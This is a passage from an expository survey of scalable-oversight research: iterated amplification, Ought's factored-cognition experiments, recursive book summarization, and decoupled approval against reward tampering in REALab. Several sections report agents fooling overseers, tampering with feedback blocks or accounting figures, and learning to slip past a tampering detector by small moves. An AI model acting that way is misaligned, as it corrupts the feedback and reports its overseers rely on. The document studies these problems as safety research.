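The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a search finds better moves than a neural network would choose and the network then learns to choose those moves directly. Go's rules determine who won, but in amplification, as Christiano and colleagues stress, the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how the expert splits questions and combines the answers. If the question were which of two transit systems to build, the expert would have to weigh shorter journeys against a higher cost, and the model would have to learn those values along with the facts.

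### Learning by imitation or by approval

There are two ways to train the new model on the work of the amplified overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls them imitative and approval-based amplification. Under imitation, the overseer works out that the answer is box 5, and the model trains to produce the same answer. Under approval, the model proposes an answer, and the overseer uses copies of the model to help judge it. The model then trains to give whatever answer would get the highest rating:

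$$X(Q)=\arg\max_{a}\ r^{A}(Q,a)$$

This is the rule for an approval-directed agent, with a question in place of the state and an answer in place of the action. Hubinger notes that approval-based amplification could produce approval-directed agents if the overseer also checked that the model was myopic, that is, that it chose its outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. But Hugh, the overseer of 2014, was hypothetical and had extra time and resources, whereas here a real person rates the answers with help from the model being trained.

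Imitation has the simpler safety argument. Hubinger argues that with unlimited data and a perfect learner, the model would reproduce HCH, a tree made entirely of people. Training on approval instead leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier model. This gives the model a direct incentive to fool that person. It might propose an idea that sounds compelling but is useless, and the method will look better than it is if the flaw takes years to appear.

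People can often recognize a good idea they could not have had themselves. A model trained on approval can offer such ideas, while one trained on imitation can offer only what the overseer would have produced. In 2016 Christiano already had the intuition that a version of HCH based on maximizing a person's evaluation could probably match the full ability of the underlying learner, and that one based on predicting the person's answer probably could not. He also reportedly worried about what happens when the overseer becomes too clever for the model to copy. A weak chess player who copies as many of a grandmaster's moves as he can may leave out the one that made the rest work. If the grandmaster instead rates the player's moves, the player can look for the best plan he can carry out.

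According to *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, summaries of the scheme usually present distillation as supervised learning (training on example answers), while Christiano and others working on it usually had reinforcement learning in mind. The list adds that the literature had neglected a problem reinforcement learning creates, which is whether the reward describes what people want. Hubinger mentions a compromise in which the person first works out their own answer and then rates the model's answer by how close it comes. That would lead back to HCH, but it would give up the chance to learn from answers nobody would have thought of.

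### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. They trained the model by imitation and used a hand-written program in place of the human expert. For each task, the program could split a question and combine the answers. It could also look up certain basic facts, such as what a single slip says, and the results were always correct. A second model learned to imitate the program and then generated most of the training data, so the researchers rarely had to run the program.

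| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where a chain of up to 63 slips leads | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | the value of a variable, given 64 definitions that build on each other | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over every input that matches a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network of 64 | 24,000 |
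| Union find | the label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning, and took about twice as much computation per question because the system had to generate its own training answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of demonstrations in the table. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, says the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

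The result is meaningful because training could easily have failed. The model was learning from answers that depended on its own earlier answers, with nobody to correct them, and it might have settled on nonsense. Starting with small puzzles helped. The researchers moved to larger ones only when the model was predicting at least 85% of its training answers correctly, and they did the same for supervised learning. They also used an average of the model's recent versions to answer the sub-questions, which seemed to make training more stable.

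The saving in demonstrations is less impressive than it looks, because someone who can write a program that splits these puzzles perfectly already knows how to solve them, if slowly. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, and said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting problems at all. OpenAI presented amplification as a safety technique, but the experiments did not test safety, since the only possible failure in a puzzle about slips in boxes is naming the wrong box.

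### From actions to answers

Arthur acted in the world, for example by driving across a bridge, whereas the model in the 2018 paper answers questions, most of them fragments of a larger question. This shift began with bootstrapping, where Hugh could already ask Arthur how to rate an action. Any decision can be posed as a question, such as "Which of these two transit systems should the city build?", but the amplified overseer now spends nearly all its effort on pieces of reasoning.

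This removes some of the danger that approval-direction was designed to avoid, because a sub-answer can affect the world only through the people and models that read it. It also brings the idea much closer to step-by-step supervision of a maths solution, where the judge also evaluates a piece of reasoning.

An important difference, though, is that in amplification the steps exist only during training. Christiano and colleagues say that the trained model discards the decomposition and will generally reach its answers in some other way. They count this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately. For an overseer it is also a disadvantage, because the expert approved of one way of getting to box 5 and the finished model may use another that nobody has examined.

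Later work has used the tree of questions for other purposes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which credits amplification as an inspiration, splits a complex task into a tree of small decisions. At each one, a user who need not be an expert picks or ranks options, and the system uses those preferences in later decisions. The tree collects the user's preferences, but the user still does the judging, and no model is trained to replace the tree.

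### Does safety survive each round?

Christiano's 2017 argument for safety works like a proof by induction. It starts with a person who means no harm. If training on that person's judgments is reliable, the resulting agent means no harm either. If the person can then work with copies of the agent without the combined system acquiring new aims, that stronger system is also safe and can train the next agent. He said nobody had yet formalized either step.

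**Errors that compound.** Christiano recognized that a small chance of failure might grow exponentially from round to round. Suppose that each newly trained model gets 1% of its answers wrong even when its overseer was right, and that every question needs two correct sub-answers. If the errors are independent and any wrong sub-answer spoils the result, accuracy after $n$ rounds is

$$0.99^{\,2^{n}-1}$$

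This is 73% after five rounds and close to zero after ten. In the experiment, a correct answer depended on several correct answers at the level below, so accuracy fell with each extra level of splitting, but only slightly.

An overseer can reduce such errors by checking the model's answers. In the shortest-path task, when the model named the next point on a route, the splitting program tested whether that point was adjacent to the starting point and returned a question mark if it was not. An overseer could also ask several copies of the model the same question, but they may all make the same mistake because they are the same model. Value judgments are also harder to test than steps in a network. A model that learns a general method can do better than the formula suggests, because it no longer depends on a long chain of separate answers.

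**Knowledge the overseer lacks.** Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. An overseer can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but would find it much harder to confirm that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky thought a perfect imitation of a person would avoid this problem, since it would have only the properties the person has, and he called this the central attraction of amplification. But he expected the protection to disappear quickly if the imitation was imperfect.

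Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said he did not rely on it. He wanted an overseer smarter than the agent, with some access to the agent's thinking, perhaps through a second model that shares the agent's internal parameters and explains what the agent is doing. Amplification is supposed to make the overseer smarter than the agent, but Hubinger points out that this is not guaranteed. The overseer is at least as strong as any system the model learned to imitate, but the model may find a more efficient way to do the same work and become stronger than the systems it imitated. Even a weaker model might manage to hide something from the overseer if hiding is easier than finding. Christiano called overseeing an agent's hidden thinking a hard problem, and said that proof that it is impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

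A model that helps to judge itself could learn to corrupt the ratings in a way that rewards further corruption, much like the universal answer in HCH. To counter this, Christiano suggested that the person sometimes judge without the model's help, or use an older version of the model.

**Safe parts in an unsafe whole.** Yudkowsky also objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He compared amplification to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding the language. The room may produce fluent Chinese, but the man has no control over what the text means. Similarly, if thousands of people each handle a fragment of a plan that none of them understands, their good intentions cannot steer it.

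Christiano replied that he was not claiming that safe parts always make a safe whole. He thought systems become dangerous when something in them searches hard for the wrong thing, so the parts should be combined in ways that add ability without adding such a search. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out such a search collectively, and that amplification would then face the original problem again. His reply makes the claim more modest, but the designer still has to distinguish harmless ways of combining answers from harmful ones, and the induction argument provides no way to do this.

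Amplification may fail on questions that cannot be split into smaller ones. Yudkowsky doubted that people who each had one day, and started it knowing only arithmetic, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Hubinger similarly argued that if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, the tree will fail on those problems.

Christiano and colleagues answered that splitting a task among copies of a model does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answer is still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another, and unlike the members of a human organization, they have no competing interests to manage. This is a good answer to the complaint that teamwork is wasteful, but it does not address the possibility that progress stops. The 10% gain has to be available again after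 every round, and if extra copies no longer help at some level of ability, further rounds will not improve the model.

Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) is more pessimistic, and expects systems built this way to matter about as much to the problem of superintelligence as search engines do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats the matter as open. It warns that splitting a task can cause failures when sub-questions are vague or lose their context, and says that researchers still do not know which tasks split usefully.

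Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a fact, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. Ought began testing whether human participants could solve problems in small pieces. The full loop has been tested much less, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

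## Experiments in factored cognition

Amplification depends on the hypothesis that people and models can solve hard problems in small pieces, each understandable without seeing the whole. Ought called this approach *factored cognition*. Ought (2018) set out to learn whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" could answer difficult questions together.

A piece is a question or a stretch of work, together with whatever the worker may read while doing it. The main experiments set the limits in different ways:

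| Experiment | One piece of work | What limited the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, 2018 | answer a question or split it further | usually 90 seconds |
| Maths relay, 2018 | continue a stranger's notes | 10 minutes |
| Choosing between experts, 2019 | pick the better of two answers | 650 characters of reading |
| Checking arguments, 2020 | judge one step of an argument | 400 to 600 characters of reading |
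| Book summaries, 2021 | summarize a passage or a set of summaries | no access to the rest of the book |

### People working in small pieces

In a December update, Ought (2018) described two web apps it had built for these experiments. In the first, Mosaic, a participant opened a question and either answered it or wrote sub-questions for others. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought believed the groups could have solved most or all of the questions with more time. Time limits also made people frantic, and Ought concluded that character limits would work better.

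The second app, Relay, let people divide the work however they liked. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next. There were 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. Participants solved four, though 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work. Some parts of the puzzles could be solved separately. A participant quoted in *solving math problems by relay* recalled that one puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

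Ought treated all this as practice in running experiments, and said only that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers in pieces and asked them to check answers in pieces instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons:

1. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of small pieces.
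2. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku.
3. Producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of sub-questions.
4. A demonstration shows a learner one good answer, but a learner that cannot copy it exactly also needs to know which of its own attempts are better. Evaluation supplies that as a reward.

The fourth reason is also the main argument for training amplification on approval instead of imitation.

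In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review. Two experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to trick the judge. The judge could read 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Another judge then chose between two answers to each of those questions, and this continued until a judge could choose without asking any questions. Nobody could misquote the review. More than 60 people took part, for over 150 hours a week in total.

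In a 2019 talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gave the example of Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. A judge who knows nothing about the plan cannot tell whether it had fundamental flaws or failed only because commanders opposed it. An expert who is asked for an argument points out that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. Further judges ask whether that argument is strong and whether the presenters thought the method would work at scale. The last judge only has to compare two quotations, one of which mentions the presenters' doubts.

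Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants made avoidable mistakes, and the strategies they invented tended to suit only this game. The trees also grew as large as before. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest.

### One step of an argument at a time

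Ought (2020) ran a simpler experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim from sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. At least four people judged every step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

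The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges had | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (2 of 2) | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, judged in separate steps | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%, so the judges learned something from the arguments. But Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Other settings reduced the score from 69% to 59% or 55%. Ought also could not show that deeper arguments beat shallower ones, the comparison that matters most for amplification, which relies on depth.

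Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made this clear, but no short quotation did. Judges also failed to notice when key evidence was absent, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims they accepted under one setting.

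Requiring every step to pass keeps out bad arguments but also rejects good ones. If judges independently passed each sound step 90% of the time, they would accept a sound four-step argument 66% of the time ($0.9^4$) and a sound twenty-step argument only 12% of the time. Longer arguments therefore need much more reliable judges, or several judges for each step.

Ought had planned follow-up experiments with deeper trees and longer texts. Evans (2020) announced the results of the first experiments in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on the post, calling the results inconclusive and asking what had happened to the follow-up. Ought had moved on to forecasting tools. Stuhlmüller explained in a forum comment that the bottleneck in forecasting turned out to be the research and reasoning behind a forecast, so Ought decided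 to work on that. This led to Elicit, which Ought built from language-model tasks such as search, summarization and classification. Ought had used human participants in its experiments because the models of 2019 could not do open-ended reasoning. In Elicit, it still divided the work into small tasks but gave them to models.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a similar division of labour on novels. The OpenAI team included Christiano, and Jeff Wu had earlier helped Ought with its language models. The method works as follows:

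1. A fixed program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, around 200 passages for a typical book.
2. A version of GPT-3 summarizes each passage, with summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The same model summarizes 10 to 13 of those summaries together, then summarizes the results, and so on until one summary covers the book.
4. To train the model, people write example summaries for some of these tasks and the model learns to imitate them.
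5. People then compare pairs of the model's summaries. A reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the summarizer to satisfy it.

A person took over 13 hours to read and summarize a book, more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. People could therefore supervise the training without reading the books.

Each summary was a separate episode and no reward passed between summaries, so training never favoured a passage summary for making a later one look good. Myopic optimization aims for this property. Wu and colleagues adopted it for the practical reason that their human judgments were about single summaries.

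The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, later than the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human summaries earned the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries of individual parts, because mistakes in lower-level summaries carried over into higher-level ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. The model cannot correct this at the next level, because its input there is the mistaken summary. A clue that matters only at the end of a mystery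 may be lost in the same way, and so may a slow build-up of resentment if each sign of it seems too minor to mention.

Human feedback could not catch such mistakes either, because raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received. A faithful summary of faulty summaries could therefore get the top rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the book, but the models could not take in enough text and rating would have been harder. Raters also agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on the first small part of it, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

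Unlike Christiano's amplification, this method has no distillation step. The intermediate summaries remain when the model is used, so a reader who doubts a statement can often trace it back to the passage it came from.

### Finding and repairing the faulty step

Ought used that kind of tracing to improve Elicit's answers to questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Iterated Decomposition*. A programmer writes a program that splits a task into several calls to a language model, then runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the programmer reads the inputs and outputs of each call to find the one that failed. The programmer then splits that call into smaller ones, rewrites its instructions or gives it more context, and runs the program again.

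Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from it. In one task, it had to determine whether medical trials had used a placebo, and it was wrong about 14 of them. All 14 had used one, but each time the method had failed to pick the paragraph with the clearest statement of this. The repaired program asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers.

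| Task | Test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

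The last row is the best evidence that the repairs generalize, because the researchers developed the method on medical trials. But splitting does not account for all the gains. On the question about keeping to the treatment, better paragraph selection raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and the rest of the gain came from showing the model examples of experts' answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task but only 10% on the second.

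The programmers also learned from the traces that some of their own ideas were wrong. They had added a chain of steps that copied how they reasoned, by listing the groups in a trial and checking whether any had received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing.

Reppert and colleagues call this process supervision, but they always had the correct answer and used it to find the failures. Their method is a way to repair a process once someone knows its result is wrong. They did not test whether people can spot a bad step when nobody knows the answer, which is the situation amplification is meant for.

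### Do hard problems split?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most hard problems do not split this way, in a post he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. His main evidence was that companies have every incentive to divide difficult thinking among their staff, yet do it badly even when everyone means well. For example, he argued that a business owner and a lawyer will usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. A participant in Ought's relay had also told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that puzzles got solved when one person ignored the notes and worked out the whole solution alone.

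Wentworth accepted that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But he argued that a plan to make AI safe by splitting problems needs nearly all of them to split, because a single sub-problem that doesn't can make the whole effort fail. He also expected a very large tree to pass persuasive messages upward whether or not they were true.

Wei Dai replied that economists mostly blame the inefficiency of organizations on their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one model would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still struggled to coordinate. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, added that copies of a model could learn an elaborate way of working together once, whereas a company has to teach every employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that anyone relying on this should be testing such methods on people now.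 Shah had also predicted, before anyone played, that the relay would struggle. He estimated that it would take over 50 times as long as he would alone to solve one of the puzzles, and thought that giving each person half an hour would have been much more promising.

Shah's forecast makes the relay weaker evidence against factored cognition, since a supporter of the idea expected strangers with ten minutes each to fail. The book summaries are better evidence for Wentworth. One model did all the work, so there were no office politics or conflicting interests, but it still mistook a dance for a marriage proposal because the passage it received lacked the context. Using identical workers does not solve that problem, although longer passages would. A commenter with experience of engineering teams similarly wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining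 things to each other until their knowledge overlaps, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

Answering every sub-question correctly may not be enough either. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a language model got the main question wrong about 40% of the time even when it could answer all the sub-questions correctly. Having the model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap. Models have improved greatly since then.

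### From pieces to steps

These experiments turned a long task into a record of steps that a person could judge one at a time. Wu and colleagues attached a reward to each step, and Ought's argument-checkers rejected a conclusion if any step leading to it failed. Factored cognition is also directly linked to the later work on maths through Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, the first author of the 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback. Stuhlmüller named him, among others, when a reader asked who was still pursuing factored cognition. Reppert and colleagues cite both that comparison and Christiano's approval-directed agents as sources for process supervision.

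A maths solution avoids the worst difficulty of factored cognition, judging without context, because it is short enough for the judge of one step to read the problem and everything written so far. But when the solution is written as one continuous text, nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Reppert and colleagues point out that a program can guarantee this by passing the reasoning to a separate call that has no other way to solve the task.

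## Decoupled approval and the naming of process and outcome

The idea of training an agent on a person's ratings of its individual actions predates its use in AI safety. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed it in *TAMER* so that people who cannot program could teach a machine, and so that the machine would need fewer attempts than trial and error usually takes. Six years later, Christiano proposed much the same idea for safety reasons. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind turned it into a training method meant to remove an agent's incentive to corrupt its own ratings.

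### Training by praise and scolding

In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent trains a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, to predict the feedback for action $a$ in state $s$, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

As in approval-direction, the rule has no sum over later steps. Knox and Stone left it out because they assumed the trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when rating it. Without the sum, the agent also avoids the difficult task of crediting late rewards to earlier actions.

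Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nine people train agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the best self-taught program in their comparison cleared 5. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. One would expect an agent that relies on its trainer's judgment to improve quickly and then level off at a low score, though its simple model may also have limited its performance.

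TAMER treats feedback as a measure of the action alone, although Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Participants first watched the dog make two attempts, which were bad, acceptable or good depending on the group. On the third attempt, the dog took the same acceptable route for every group. Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from -50 to 50, and the average was 9.8 in the group that had seen bad attempts, -18.3 in the acceptable group and -10.8 in the good group.

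People apparently rate an action against what the agent usually does. In reinforcement learning this quantity is the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total to expect if the agent just behaves as usual. MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method, COACH, that uses the trainer's feedback $f$ as an estimate of the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to neural networks, gives a compact form of the update:

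$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and scolding moves them the other way.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot. They used COACH to teach it five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. It could also unlearn a behaviour after further praise. When the trainer had given many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, a single further reward made the robot drive off, because the smaller total lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying.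 Under COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the behaviour.

Neither method adds up feedback over time, which avoids a practical problem. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents that treat human feedback as a reward to accumulate often learn to repeat a cycle of praised actions, like the footballer that keeps touching the ball. So researchers who only wanted training to work had already found a use for myopic optimization.

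### When the agent can reach the feedback

TAMER and COACH assume that the agent cannot reach the keys the trainer presses to give feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption to study *tampering*, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces or carries its feedback.

One of their examples is an AI that runs a trading firm and earns reward for net profit. The firm owns assets that are hard to value, and the AI finds small changes to the accounting program that make the profit look larger. The owners could discover this by selling everything, but doing so regularly would be expensive. The problem is that the AI can change the reported profit, not that the owners chose a bad measure, since profit is what they want.

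In the formal model of Kumar and colleagues, the agent can send the overseer a query $k$, such as a possible action, at every step. The overseer's true feedback is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a version that the state of the world may have corrupted. The researchers evaluate the agent with a separate true reward that it never sees.

REALab is a simulated 3D world built on this model. It stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other also corrupts every later reading. A standard reinforcement learning agent whose task was to collect apples went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.

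### One update of decoupled approval

Myopic approval does not solve this problem completely. If an agent is standing beside the blocks, moving them can raise its rating immediately, without any long plan. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, therefore separated the action that the agent carries out from the action that the overseer rates. One update works as follows:

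1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy, and independently draws a second action $k$ from the same policy.
3. It carries out $a$, which takes the world to a new state, $s'$.
4. The overseer rates $k$ as a choice in state $s$. The agent receives $\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is whatever corruption the new state adds.
5. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to that rating:

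$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

This is the COACH formula with $k$ in place of $a$. The agent may draw the same action twice by chance, but carrying out an action no longer affects whether the overseer rates it.

A small test case in the paper has two actions, which can be thought of as working and tampering. The overseer's true rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives.

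| Action rated | Action carried out | True rating | Added by tampering | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Tamper | Work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the overseer always rates the action the agent carried out, only the top and bottom rows can occur. Tampering is then rated 10 and working is rated 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, the middle rows can also occur. Suppose the agent tampers with probability $p$. The average rating is $1+10p$ when the overseer rates working and $10p$ when the overseer rates tampering. Tampering inflates both averages by $10p$, so working leads by 1 for any $p$, as it does in the true ratings.

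The general proof takes one line. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any increases are offset by decreases. The remaining term is the update the agent would have received if tampering were impossible.

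An overseer could get the same protection by rating every proposal before the agent acts, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at each step, whereas decoupling lets the ratings come later. Christiano's scheme with the learners A and B never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored. Decoupled approval uses random sampling to separate scored proposals from executed actions in a similar way.

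However, drawing the action taken and the action asked about separately does not guarantee that they stay independent over training. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action and corrects it after every rating. This version drew the two separately, but without an extra adjustment it usually learned to tamper in the two-action test. As its estimates shift, it sometimes favours tampering, and then it is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Over training, questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings. The adjustment gives larger corrections to actions that the agent seldom asks about. With this change, the agent favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the adjustment and none without any decoupling.

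### What the proof assumes

The proof requires corruption to add the same amount to every rating in a given state. Christiano's example of an action that makes Hugh add 0.2 to all his ratings meets this requirement, but his example of hacking Hugh does not, because a hacked Hugh rates hacking higher and being left alone lower. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings in particular *self-aggrandizing*, and acknowledge that the proof's assumption is too strong for many real settings.

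Decoupling still helps somewhat in Hugh's case. Suppose the agent hacks him with probability $p$ and each hack wears off before the next rating. With the ratings from Christiano's example, leaving him alone gets a higher average rating than hacking him if $p$ is below about 47%. This is the same threshold as for Arthur, but it now depends on the agent's habits instead of Arthur's beliefs. An agent that starts out rarely hacking would learn to hack even less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this holds more widely when self-aggrandizing actions are rare, but they did not prove it. If a single hack changes Hugh for good, every later rating comes from the hacked Hugh, and drawing actions separately does not help.

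They also assume that the overseer understands the world well enough for the best-rated action to be the best one in the long run. Decoupling makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because the overseer often has to judge an action that the agent doesn't take, and so can't see its results. Uesato and colleagues suggest amplification as one way to help a human overseer do this.

### Apples and blocks

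The main experiment took place in a REALab room with small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as involving tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

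| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

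"Policy gradient" refers to the update described above. The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks and presumably just bumped into them, so that row serves as a baseline.

Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic approval. Agents trained that way gathered apples as intended and tampered only when their route took them past the blocks. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the baseline for one algorithm and close to it for the other. The overseer's ratings did not account for tampering, so the result did not depend on the overseer being able to recognize it.

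The penalty, by contrast, worked only when the detector recognized tampering. The detector had caught all tampering by a standard agent in episodes it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In another task, where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, the ratings did discourage tampering. All the myopic agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, so decoupling brought no further improvement. Decoupling helped more in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments with heavy corruption. Decoupled approval came within 20% of the overseer's own score in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

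The ratings in these experiments came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true score, not from people, and training ran for about 100 million steps. The blocks were also a mild test, because moving one does not make an overseer start to approve of moving blocks. The results support the theory under conditions close to those it assumes. They do not show whether people could supply such ratings, or what happens when an agent can change people's minds.

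### Process and outcome as two ends of a spectrum

Decoupled approval puts no limit on what a single action is or on how the agent arrives at it. The agent in the apple room was a neural network whose reasoning nobody inspected. Ought, which had spent years on factored cognition, cared most about that reasoning. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun set out its position in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and gave names to two ends of a spectrum:

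- **Process-based systems** consist of "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".
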